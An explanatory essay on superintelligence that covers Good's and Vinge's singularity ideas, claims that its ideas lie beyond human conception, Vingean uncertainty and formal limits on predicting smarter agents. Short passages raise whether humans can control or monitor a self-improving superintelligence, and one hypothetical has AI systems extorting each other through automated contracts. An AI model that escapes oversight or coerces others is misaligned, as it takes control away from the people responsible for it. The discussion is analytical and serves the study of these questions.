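# Superintelligence Beyond Imagination: How Fast It Might Emerge, What Can Be Foreseen and How to Plan

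## What is being claimed about superintelligence

Superintelligence is usually defined as the philosopher Nick Bostrom described it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as a hypothetical intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in *AI as IA*, 2025). For a long time, the subject was discussed mainly in science fiction and by a handful of mathematicians. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe that many of the largest AI organisations now treat human-level machine intelligence as a target for the next decade, and they ask what might come after it.

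Many people who expect superintelligence also expect it to do things nobody can now imagine. This could mean at least four separate claims, and whether these people are right depends a good deal on which one they mean.

### Superintelligence and AGI

Bostrom's definition requires breadth, so it excludes AlphaGo, a DeepMind program with superhuman skill at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It leaves open what the intellect runs on and whether it is conscious. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) had already defined superintelligence similarly, as an intellect that far outdoes even the cleverest people in almost every field, from original scientific work to social skills and wisdom. It excluded companies and the scientific community on the grounds that they are not intellects and that they do many things worse than a single brain does,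 such as hold a conversation.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the nearer milestone. The term usually means AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work, but researchers define it differently. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), require the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they score systems from 0% to 100% on the kinds of test psychologists give people. Genewein and colleagues require only the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has spoken of a system able to do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can. A machine could meet one of these definitions and fail another, so a predicted date for AGI means little unless the definition is given. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), which collects several such definitions,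 objects that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. That is a fair objection to the word "general", but we can still ask whether a machine can do what people do.

There may be no clear step from AGI to superintelligence. Current systems already beat people at many tasks and fall short at others, and Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman in many respects. They therefore set a high threshold for superintelligence. The system would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because better tools make people more capable, and experts allowed to use any tool could match a superintelligence by first building one.

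This definition is stricter than Bostrom's from 1998. A machine much smarter than any individual scientist but less capable than a whole research field would meet his definition but not this one. The difference matters for claims about imagination because people already live among institutions that can do what no single member could, and they do not usually find those institutions inconceivable.

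Genewein and colleagues also use a measure of intelligence that two of them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, devised earlier. It scores an agent by its average performance over every computable task, with more weight on simpler tasks. An ideal agent called AIXI, which no computer can run exactly, earns the highest possible score. Superintelligence would lie somewhere between people and AIXI. AIXI has an exact mathematical definition, but that definition does not show what a machine that falls short of AIXI would invent.

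### Speed, collective and quality

Bostrom distinguishes three forms that a superintelligence might take, and they differ in how strange they would be.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, repeats Bostrom's example of a software copy of a human brain that runs ten thousand times faster than the original. It could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The arithmetic is about right, since four hours at that speed equal about four and a half years of thought.

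A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. One example would be millions of copies of an AI model working in parallel on different parts of a research programme. This form suits problems that can be divided into parts. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, illustrates the limit with the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching side by side would be only a bit quicker than one.

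A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much better at thinking, so it can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot. Bostrom compares the gap between it and humans to the gap between humans and other animals. Two decades earlier, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge made much the same distinction between "weak" and "strong" superhumanity. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's experience.

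Only this last form clearly raises the question of ideas that humans cannot have. Some human could take each step that a sped-up human mind takes, even if nobody lives long enough to retrace them all. A collective of human-level minds may produce something too large for one person to understand, but some person could understand each piece. These two forms could still raise the question indirectly, because Bostrom thinks that each form could eventually bring about the others. For example, a fast copy of an ordinary brain might spend its subjective millennia designing a better kind of brain.

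His reasons for expecting digital minds to overtake biological ones support some of the three forms better than others. Components that run ten million times faster than neurons support the case for speed, and easy, exact copying supports the case for collectives. The case for quality is more speculative. It rests largely on the idea that engineers could edit a digital mind and give it dedicated machinery, comparable to the human visual system, for subjects in which people have to rely on slow general reasoning.

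### From Good to Vinge

The modern discussion starts with the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a still better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that people would never need to make another invention, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

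Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good's argument depends on a process of repeated design, which Good left implicit. The first machine designs a second, the second designs a third, and each must be better at design than the one before. Researchers use mathematical models of self-improvement to try to establish whether such a chain would speed up or fizzle out.

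Good was much less confident about what later machines would be like than about when the first ultraintelligent machine would arrive. He expected the first to contain vast artificial neural circuits, and he believed that a theory of how brain cells work together would explain part of its behaviour. He declined to predict how the machines designed by ultraintelligent machines would work, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

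Vinge made that refusal central to the subject. By his own account he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and in January 1983 he published a short piece about it in the magazine *Omni*. In the key passage, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction under *Singularity*, he wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will have reached a turning point "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", and people would no longer be able to understand the world that came after it. He was worried partly as a science fiction writer. An author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

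Vinge gave a longer statement ten years later, in a talk for a NASA symposium. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) named four ways in which superhuman intelligence might come about: computers that "wake up", large networks together with their users, intimate links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge acknowledged that the mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of a "singularity" in history in the 1950s. Von Neumann seemed to mean ordinary technological progress that becomes too fast to follow, whereas Vinge meant a change caused by the creation of minds greater than human ones. Vinge said that science-fiction writers had been the first to feel "an opaque wall across the future", and that their most careful extrapolations now ended in the unknowable.

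Later writers replaced the image of a wall with that of a horizon. The Long Now Foundation introduces Vinge's metaphor with an account of a black hole's event horizon, the boundary past which light vanishes from view. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy credits Vinge with an "unknowable prediction horizon" beyond which we can predict nothing. Vinge sometimes spoke as absolutely as that. In a 1995 interview recorded in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, he called things "completely unknowable beyond that point", but in 2001 he said only that the aftermath would be "in some sense unknowable". In 1993 he also named the years in which he expected the event.

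The word "singularity" also has a mathematical meaning, and the two are easy to confuse. Ord uses it for a curve that climbs to infinity at a finite date. This meaning doesn't imply that prediction fails, since an equation with a singularity specifies the date exactly. Ord doubts, however, that anyone in the field expects a real process to follow the curve all the way to infinity.

### Four claims in one phrase

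A person who calls superintelligence unimaginable may mean any of the following:

- Nobody can predict its individual actions.
- Nobody can list its abilities in advance.
- Nobody could understand its ideas, even with a patient explanation.
- Nobody can forecast when it will arrive, or in what form.

Each of these can be true while the others are false. Suppose a restaurant owner is about to hire a new cook. She starts on Monday, he has a complete list of the dishes she can make, and he understands every recipe when she explains it. But she chooses each evening's menu after walking through the market, so he cannot predict which dishes she will cook.

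In another version of the story, she works through a printed menu, dish by dish, for as long as she stays, so the owner can predict every plate. But she came without references, and he doesn't know what else she can do. She may be able to bake, mend the oven or keep the accounts. He will understand any of her abilities once she shows him.

Or the menu is fixed, the list of skills is complete and the starting date is certain, but the owner can't grasp the cook's ideas because he has never had a sense of smell. When she tells him why the anise belongs with the fennel, he can repeat her words to a customer without understanding what they are about, and no further explanation will help.

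In the last version, an agency has promised the owner somebody who will follow the house recipe book exactly and do nothing else. It has not told him when, or whether he will get one full-time cook or two part-time ones. He knows exactly what will happen in his kitchen, but he cannot forecast when it will start or who will be cooking.

The claims are separable but related, since a mind with ideas that nobody can grasp would presumably have some abilities that nobody had listed. Perhaps for this reason, the literature often treats them as one. Yampolskiy defines "unknowability" as the inability to predict, precisely and consistently, which specific actions an intelligent system will take. This definition is much narrower than the word suggests, and he notes that incomprehensibility is a related but different matter. He also quotes a stronger notion, covering actions, abilities and ideas, from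 Arbital, an online encyclopedia. It describes an agent that wins by means which people "didn't imagine, couldn't invent, and wouldn't understand" even after a glimpse of them. Michael Nielsen, in a reply to Vinge that Yampolskiy reproduces, narrowed the question by replacing "unknowable" with "unpredictable", so his answer leaves open whether anyone would understand a superintelligence's ideas.

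Separating claims about a superintelligence's actions, abilities, ideas and arrival makes it easier to see what each dispute is about. The dispute over whether anyone can anticipate a smarter agent concerns its actions, and part of the evidence comes from game-playing programs that win with moves their makers did not foresee. Arguments about how far physical law limits a superintelligence concern its abilities, as does the problem of choosing well when some possibilities have never occurred to anyone. The philosophical debate over whether the human mind has a ceiling concerns ideas, as does the question of whether mathematicians and players of chess and Go can learn what machines have discovered. Models of self-improvement and the record of past predictions bear on arrival. Advice to governments and companies has to draw on several of these at once because each kind of uncertainty calls for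 different precautions. Staying prepared at all times helps when the arrival date is unknown, but is of little use when the system's abilities are unknown.

Most people in these disputes hold one of three views, or a mixture, since the views answer partly different questions. The first is that a superintelligence would think and do some things that humans cannot conceive of. The second, called Vingean uncertainty, is that people cannot predict a more capable agent's particular moves but can be fairly sure that those moves will achieve its goal. The third is that people could come to understand a superintelligence's ideas, given enough time, teaching and tools, and that the laws of nature limit what it could do.

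## The view that superintelligence lies beyond human conception

The suspicion that reality might exceed what humans can think is older than computers. In the 1920s the biologist J. B. S. Haldane suggested that the universe may be queerer than we can suppose, and the novelist Arthur C. Clarke later said something similar. Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, points out that such remarks were mostly made in passing, and often meant only that the universe is stranger than anyone can imagine yet. Haldane even predicted that people would one day look at existence from the point of view of non-human minds.

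People who say that superintelligence lies beyond human conception usually mean that humans could never grasp some of its ideas. Vinge gave this view its most famous image, several philosophers proposed a theory of why human minds might have such limits, and Wolpert, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, has argued at length that they do. The best argument for the view comes from biology. Many of the other arguments support only the weaker claim that people could not predict what a superintelligence would do.

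### Vinge's horizon

In his 1993 talk, Vinge called the singularity a point "where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He did not set out his argument formally, but it runs roughly like this:

1. People foresee events by modelling the world in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could.
2. These models work only while the minds that drive events are no greater than the minds that do the modelling.
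3. Technology will create minds greater than human ones.
4. Those minds will then drive progress, partly by creating still greater minds in less and less time.
5. From that point on, human models of what happens next will fail.

Vinge argued that greater minds would arrive and take over from humans in driving progress. He supported his claim that human models would then fail only by comparison. He said the new era would differ from the human past as much as humans differ from "the lower animals", and when he asked what would happen a month or two into it, he answered, "I have only analogies to point to".

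Some models do not depend on how clever anyone is. An engineer who knows how much fuel a rocket carries can say how high it could climb without knowing anything about the pilot. Vinge himself used old models of this sort to forecast what lies beyond the singularity. He predicted that the minds there would communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech or writing allows, and that they would copy and merge pieces of themselves. He also expected plenty of work for machines of only human ability, and he saw "glimmerings" of an ethics that might apply.

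The best defense of his view is that we can learn very little from the surviving models. We can use the fuel gauge to work out how high the plane could fly, but not where the pilot will go. If the pilot is far cleverer than we are, what we can't predict may include nearly everything we care about. We might still be fairly sure that the pilot will get where it wants to go, which is the idea behind Vingean uncertainty.

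The comparison with black holes also conflates two kinds of ignorance. *Is This the Singularity?*, an essay from autumn 2026, explains that the equations of relativity stop making sense at the singularity, which is a failure of theory. The horizon around it only hides events from outsiders, who lack information about what happens inside, but physicists can still calculate what happens just past it. Vinge's premises imply, at most, that we lack information about what greater minds will do. They do not show that people could not understand those minds' ideas if the minds chose to explain them.

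### Chimpanzees, ants and paramecia

The comparison with animals is meant to fill that gap. Chimpanzees make tools and solve puzzles, but they lack the concepts to hold any theory of physics, even a mistaken one, and they presumably don't know that they are missing something. We have no grounds for thinking that human minds are the limit. So a superintelligence might exceed us as we exceed chimpanzees, and we would be just as unaware of what we lacked.

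Wolpert takes the comparison further with the paramecium, a single-celled organism that cannot even conceive of a question, let alone answer ours about reality. He asks whether there are things "as fundamental as the very idea of questions and answers" that our brains can never imagine.

Wolpert also tries to make the comparison statistical. For each of the billions of other species that have ever lived, he asks whether it has all the abilities it would need to understand physical reality fully. The answer is always no, because each fails to understand some part of human science. We cannot answer for ourselves, so he suggests estimating the answer with Laplace's rule of succession, which predicts the next result from a run of earlier ones. After *n* failures and no successes, the rule gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next case will also fail. With a billion species, humans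 would have about one chance in a billion of being the exception.

Wolpert admits that this is crude, but a more basic problem is that the rule treats humans as a typical species, when we already know that they are not typical in abstract thought. Billions of species can't do long division, so the rule would give humans one chance in a billion of being able to do it, yet most ten-year-olds can. Wolpert's test also used human science as the standard, so the other species would have failed it whether or not humans have limits of their own.

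The animal analogy is more or less an induction from one case for the gap that matters here, since we know of only one lineage that developed abstract science. The best reply is that evolution has also taken many smaller steps, which Wolpert counts in a separate argument. Sensing the world, remembering and planning are different kinds of mental ability, and the range of kinds found across all living things has never shrunk outside the mass extinctions. New kinds often appeared when separate units joined into a larger one, as when single cells gave rise to multicellular bodies. If the trend continues, some future minds will have kinds of ability that no living species has.

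That is plausible, but people might still be able to understand those abilities. Bats find their way by echo far better than any human can, and humans worked out how they do it.

### Cognitive closure

Some philosophers have argued that human thought has limits. In his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot enable it to grasp that property. Closure is relative to a kind of mind, so a monkey may grasp what a rat cannot, and we may grasp what a monkey cannot. A property that is closed to one kind of mind may itself be quite ordinary.

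McGinn's main example was consciousness. He supposed that some natural property of the brain explains why we have experiences, and asked how anyone could discover it. Introspection shows us our experiences but not our brains. The senses show us brains only as objects in space, and nobody can see an experience by looking at a brain. He argued that inference doesn't help either, because the concepts we introduce to explain what we observe in a brain will also be physical. He concluded that the explanation exists but that humans cannot grasp it.

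The linguist Noam Chomsky reached a similar view through his work on language. He distinguishes problems, which human minds are equipped to tackle, from mysteries, which they are not. On his account, a child can learn a language from scraps of overheard speech because the child's mind comes with a structure that favours some grammars over others. The same structure prevents the child from learning other grammars, at least in the normal way. Chomsky expects our capacity for science to work similarly. One of his examples is a rat that can learn complicated mazes but will never learn one that requires a turn at every prime-numbered junction, because it has no notion of a prime number.

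Jerry Fodor generalized the point in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), under the name "epistemic boundedness". He argued that if minds have any built-in structure, as they do on almost every theory in psychology, we should expect that structure to rule out some thoughts.

This argument is better than the one from animals because it gives a reason for the limit. It assumes only that human brains have a definite makeup, which hardly anyone denies, and doesn't need humans to be typical of anything. Its weak step is moving from what a mind can do unaided to what it can do with help. Nobody is born with a feel for curved four-dimensional spacetime, yet physicists learn to work with it on paper, and some philosophers think that language and computation remove the limit altogether. A defender of closure can reply that the physicists have only stretched concepts they already had, and that the stretching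 must stop somewhere. Even so, the argument doesn't show that a machine would do better. A machine has a definite makeup too, so it may be unable to grasp other things, or the same ones.

### Wolpert's twelve questions

Wolpert notes that most careful writing about things humans cannot conceive of, including McGinn's, has dealt with consciousness. He instead examines science and mathematics through a sequence of twelve questions, beginning with several about the resources that thinking requires.

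Weight for weight, the brain uses more energy than almost any other organ. High abstract intelligence has also been extremely rare in the history of life. Wolpert explains this by arguing that it usually does an organism more harm than good, or, as he puts it, "it is stupid to be smart". We should therefore expect humans to have about the least intelligence that a social omnivore could get by with on the African savanna. Our working memory, for instance, holds only about seven items. If a complete science requires some mental abilities that were neither useful on the savanna nor by-products of useful ones, we would not have evolved them.

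The argument depends heavily on that supposition, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Early humans on the savanna didn't need quantum mechanics either, yet humans turned out to be capable of it. Wolpert recognizes this difficulty and asks how creatures that evolved to hunt and gather came to do physics. His tentative answer is a feedback loop in which language, books and computers extend our minds, and our extended minds build better technology that extends them further. But he suspects that this loop has only enlarged our original abilities and hasn't added new kinds. If so, the progress from the savanna to modern physics might be "a small divot" compared with everything we will never reach.

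He next looks for signs of narrowness in mathematics. Some come from theorems. No ordinary computer program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A machine with an "oracle", a device that answers this question instantly, could solve problems that no ordinary computer can, but it could not answer the same question about machines equipped with its own oracle. That would take a stronger oracle, and so on without end. However powerful a mind is by this measure, a more powerful one is mathematically possible.

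His more original argument concerns the form of mathematics. Every mathematical statement is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, and every proof is a finite sequence of such statements. Human language has the same form. Some writers consider this lucky, because it lets humans state the laws of nature. Wolpert imagines a cynic responding, "Gee, how lucky can you get?" An ant that could express rules only as pheromone trails might consider itself equally lucky to be able to state the laws of nature that way.

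Wolpert is similarly suspicious of category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes nearly all the others as variations on one very simple structure. Many mathematicians find that beautiful. It may show that mathematical reality is simple, but Wolpert suggests it may also show that the people who made all those fields were simple-minded.

He then tries to describe a wider mathematics. Its proofs might never end, or they might form a continuous curve instead of a list of steps, or its rules might be partly random. Mathematicians have studied some such structures, including logics with infinitely long sentences. But they define and reason about these structures using finite strings of ordinary symbols, so in Wolpert's view they can only refer to something they cannot conceive of.

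Wolpert distinguishes things we cannot conceive of from things that are merely unknown. Nobody will ever find out how many cells a particular dinosaur had, but anyone can understand the question. He also sets aside the limits proved by Kurt Gödel and other logicians, including his own ladder of oracles, because we can describe them. He thinks we can never rule out the existence of things we cannot conceive of, because they might always be affecting what we observe. In practice we cannot confirm that they exist either, since we would have to do so with the same limited minds. He thinks we might get indirect evidence, though. It could come from a computer that exceeds the known limits of computation, from devices attached to our brains, from conversations with whales or aliens, or from successors with larger minds than ours, whether biological or artificial. He expects such successors within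 50 to 100 years and ends by suggesting that we ask them.

This case applies to superintelligence less easily than it might seem. An AI on a digital computer also works with finite strings from a finite alphabet, and nobody has built an oracle. If using such strings limits human thought, it limits the AI's thought too. The AI could handle strings much too long for any person to read, but their length alone would not make them a new kind of idea.

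Wolpert's prediction about AI rests on a different argument. He imagines AI systems making automatic contracts with one another, and a third system extorting money from one party by threatening to make side payments that would upset the deal. These contracts can contain any computer program, so no general method can predict what they will do. He concludes that the singularity will come from networks of machines rather than from a single machine. This argument is about prediction, and it relies on the kind of theorem he had set aside. It also proves less than he says, because many programs are easy to predict even though no method works for all of them.

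### Talking about what nobody can conceive

It is natural to suspect that claims about inconceivable things are empty, because if we can't conceive of something, it is not clear what we are talking about when we say that it exists. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued along similar lines in 1974 that we could not recognise something as a language if we had no hope of translating it.

Wolpert's essay has a related problem. He uses a finite string of English sentences to argue that finite strings may be inadequate, so something they cannot express might refute his argument. He replies that mathematicians are in the same position. Gödel proved that no consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency, yet mathematicians still trust their theorems. The mere possibility that something beyond our grasp could refute an argument is not a reason to reject it.

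This answers the charge that the essay undermines itself, but not the charge of emptiness. A better reply to the second charge is that a general statement can make sense, and be true, even when nobody can give an example. For instance, there are whole numbers that no one will ever write down. Everybody understands this sentence, though nobody can write down such a number as an example, because it would then have been written down. "Some ideas are beyond every human mind" can likewise make sense and be true without an example.

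However, the statement is not very informative, because it leaves open what the ideas are about, whether they matter and whether a machine could have them. Wolpert says they might matter a lot. Physicists treat some events as random and take the constants of nature as given, but a more capable mind might see why those events happen and why the constants have the values they do. The claim may therefore have consequences, but we can't yet test any of them.

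### Alien minds in 2026

In 2026 some of the people who build AI began to describe it as an alien mind. In *An Alien Mind*, published in September, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) recalls a night in 2023 when he and a colleague realised that machines meaningfully smarter than themselves would appear in their lifetimes. He adds that "we already see the shape of these systems", which suggests that he does not consider them inconceivable. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns Of AI Risks, Calls For Slower Development*, he is concerned that the systems' intelligence comes from large-scale computation and not from a design that people can easily interpret, so their reasoning can differ a good deal from ours.

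On 20 November, a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, made with the company's AI model Claude. Two days later, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, described the work on X as completed "with the help of an alien mind that we don't understand" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). Elon Musk wrote the same day, "Welcome to the Singularity".

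Only a small part of Wang's post reports things that anyone had observed. It describes a proof that mathematicians had not fully digested. The proof had passed several computer checks, according to Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, though other outlets still described it as unverified. The post also reports that AI models had begun to excel at a hard American school mathematics competition in December 2024 and had since become much better at writing code.

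Wang goes on to predict that models will automate AI research and become "clearly superhuman at improving themselves". He also says that nearly every field could advance "at a pace beyond what humans can understand or monitor", in a passage quoted by The News International's *'Superintelligence is arriving'*. He gets from his observations to these predictions by ranking problems by difficulty. He argues that the Riemann Hypothesis is harder than the central problems of almost any other field, so a machine that can prove it is clever enough for the others, and the remaining obstacles are know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. This puts all intellectual work on a single scale of difficulty, but a system that is superb at proofs might still lack the judgement to choose which experiment to run, which seems to be more than "plumbing".

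Even if Wang is right about all of this, he has not shown that the machine has ideas beyond human conception. People can understand what a mind produces without understanding how it works. Lichtenberg reports that Levent Alpöge, the mathematician behind the proof, plans to explain it in talks and in writing, which he would have little reason to do if he thought no one could follow it. It is normal for mathematicians not to have digested a major proof after two days. Wang's worry about pace is serious, but it concerns how much time people would have, and more time would not help them understand an idea that was beyond human conception.

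Common Dreams quotes two of Wang's critics. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein denies that superintelligence is coming at all. The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian agreed with much of the post but complained that it offered no real alternative. Wang later stressed that the path he had described was not inevitable.

Wang also wrote that it is "hard to imagine" people keeping control of unconstrained self-improvement or of a superintelligence "1000x smarter" than they are, as quoted by Giella (2026) in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*. How strongly a failure to imagine something suggests that it is impossible depends on how likely we would be to think of it if it were possible. Similarly, if you search a small flat for your keys and don't find them, they are probably somewhere else, but a glance around a warehouse tells you much less. Wang's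 failure to imagine control is some evidence that it is impossible, because many capable people have looked for ways to control such machines, but the search is far from complete.

The same test can't show whether inconceivable ideas exist, because people would fail to think of one either way. The best reply is that the case for such ideas doesn't depend on the test. It can rest on what is known about the brain, which uses a lot of energy, has a definite structure and evolved for other purposes. These facts make some limit on human thought likely, but they don't show where the limit lies or whether a superintelligence would get past it.

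## The view that its actions cannot be predicted but its results partly can

A superintelligence could constantly surprise people even if they were able to understand every idea it had. Chess computers already do this on a small scale. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, its programmers could not reliably predict its moves. Anyone who could would have been able to play as well as Deep Blue by making the moves they predicted. But the programmers knew it would play to win, and the better they made it, the surer they could be that it would succeed.

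Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* generalises the point to any domain too complicated for perfect play, where less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. As a program improves, we therefore become less sure of its next move and more sure of the final result, which is called Vingean uncertainty. Although named after Vinge, the idea contradicts his claim that everything beyond the singularity is unknowable.

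### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

Chess ratings show how confident such a prediction can be. The Elo system gives every player a number. It predicts player A's average score against player B, with a draw worth half a point, as

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Suppose that a master with a rating of 2,300 plays the program Stockfish, whose rating is about 3,700 according to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*. The gap is 1,400 points, so the master's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^3.5), or about 0.0003. The master would have to play more than 3,000 games to expect a single point. Stockfish's rating is also over 800 points above the human record, so even the highest-rated player in history could expect only about one point in a hundred games. The formula is rough for gaps this large, but nobody would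 bet on the human.

The formula uses only the two players' ratings, so someone who does not know how a knight moves can use it to predict the result, even though a grandmaster would not understand the moves that lead to it.

This prediction assumes that both sides start with the same pieces. One amateur rated about 1,100 won nine out of ten games against Stockfish when it started without its queen, but only about one in fifty when it was missing just a rook. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* similarly argues that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, is superhuman only from even starting positions. A big enough disadvantage can therefore cancel out superior skill, but it is hard to know in advance how big it has to be. Another program, trained to play without a queen by exploiting typical human mistakes, reached ratings between about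 2,000 and 2,900 on the website Lichess, depending on the time limits.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an everyday example in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). A friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive. He needs to know only that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city. He doesn't need to know where in the city they started.

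In a later discussion of *Belief in Intelligence*, one reader objected that coin tosses behave the same way, though a coin isn't intelligent. Nobody can predict each toss, but about half will be heads. A commenter on the original *Belief in Intelligence*, answering a similar objection about pinball machines, argued that we can work out where the ball will end up once we know the probability of each bounce. But we can't work out that Kasparov will win from the probabilities we would assign to each of his moves, because for that we need to know that he is trying to win.

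Suppose you play chess against Deep Blue and, before each of its moves, write down how likely you think each legal move is. Then you play a second machine, which picks its moves at random using the probabilities you would give Deep Blue in the same position. Your forecasts for the two machines are therefore the same in any given position, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and might well beat the second machine. If a move looks terrible, you suspect you have missed something when Deep Blue makes it, but assume it is a blunder when the random machine makes it.

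Someone who could work out every consequence of the rules of chess could not predict a game's result independently of its moves, because their beliefs about the moves would settle what to believe about the result. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, explain in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* that the rules determine a vast structure of possible games, most of which we cannot see. A stronger player knows more about that structure, so a surprising move from one is evidence about consequences of the rules that we had not worked out.

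### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy offers a short proof that nobody can predict a superintelligence's decisions. A person who could predict them accurately could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no such person can exist.

Yampolskiy's proof extends the argument about Deep Blue to everything an intelligent system might do. The argument works well for chess, because playing chess consists entirely of choosing moves. How much it proves elsewhere depends on the words "precisely and consistently" in his definition of unknowability. One unpredicted decision is enough to refute the claim that somebody can predict every decision, so even a successful proof leaves open whether people would fail to predict one decision in a million or nearly all of them. Yampolskiy accepts that predictions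 can do better than chance. He suggests measuring surprise by how much an observer's beliefs change on seeing the action, and offers a rule of thumb, which the proof does not support, that surprise is proportional to the gap in intelligence.

Predicting some decisions doesn't require equal intelligence. If you leave your queen where Stockfish can take it for nothing, you know that it will. People can even foresee some of its mistakes. The essay on Stockfish describes a position in which White has extra pieces that are useless. A person can see that the game will be a draw, but Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until somebody plays the position out.

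Slow simulation is a more serious problem for the proof. A reader of Arbital pointed out that a person could work through Deep Blue's computations by hand and so predict its exact moves. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second, so a clerk who worked through one position per second without stopping would need more than a thousand years to reproduce three minutes of its computation. But Yampolskiy's proof doesn't mention time, and the clerk would predict every move precisely and consistently without having to know that the calculation is about chess.

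The clerk, the program and the paper together do play as well as Deep Blue, but the proof requires the person to be as smart as the machine, and the clerk only carries out the machine's instructions. Arbital deals with this by adding the condition that people cannot predict the moves "without machine aid", which is much like the limit on tools in Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence. With that condition and a time limit, the argument is sound, but it covers only what an unaided person can predict in the time available.

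Developers have the system's code, so they can run a copy and watch what it does before they release the original. This is enough to predict many chess programs, since the copy will make the same move from the same position. It is harder to test a system that acts in the world this way, because it responds to prices, messages and people, and the developers would have to supply the copy with everything the original will later encounter. They would also be running a superintelligence during the test, with whatever dangers that brings.

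Yampolskiy mentions two results that seem to rule out shortcuts for predicting what a program will do. Rice's theorem shows that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will behave in some particular way. Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility is that we can find out what some programs do only by running them. As with Wolpert's contracts, many particular programs remain easy to predict. Yampolskiy also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible physical processes become predictable when described coarsely, without the small-scale details. This fits the chess example, since "Stockfish wins" is a very coarse description of a game.

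### Legg's theorem

A theorem by Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, gives the intuition behind Yampolskiy's proof a more rigorous basis. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) considers infinite sequences of 0s and 1s that a computer program can generate. A predictor is another program that takes the sequence so far as input and outputs a guess at the next symbol. It "learns to predict" a sequence if all its guesses are correct from some point on. The complexity of a sequence or a predictor is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

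The theorem states that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have a complexity of at least about *n*. The proof has three steps:

1. Take any predictor, and build a sequence by running the predictor and always writing the opposite of its guess. The predictor gets every symbol wrong.
2. The program that writes this sequence needs only the predictor and a short instruction to flip each guess, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor.
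3. If the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, this one must have a complexity above *n*, and so the predictor's own complexity must be at least about *n*.

Legg also shows that predictors only slightly more complex than *n* can succeed, so the bound is nearly exact. But he proves that once *n* is large enough, nobody can use a given formal system of mathematics to prove that any particular predictor has this ability. He estimates that this limit on proof begins at around *n* = 1,000, which corresponds to a short program by modern standards.

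The theorem is about programs that can predict every sequence up to some level of complexity, so it doesn't rule out people predicting some things more complex than themselves. Even a very simple program can predict some extremely complex sequences. Legg's example is a long random string followed by zeros forever. The string can make the sequence as complex as we like, but a program that always guesses 0 will be right every time once the string ends.

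Something can also be complex in this sense without being intelligent, such as a telephone directory, which no short program can generate. Legg makes the important assumption that his predictors have unlimited computing time. He proves that one short, fixed predictor will eventually learn any sequence generated by a program that takes fewer than 2^*n* steps to reach the *n*th symbol, a condition any real AI system would probably meet. But the predictor tries all programs up to a length that keeps growing, so by the hundredth symbol it might need about 2^202 steps, which no computer could carry out.

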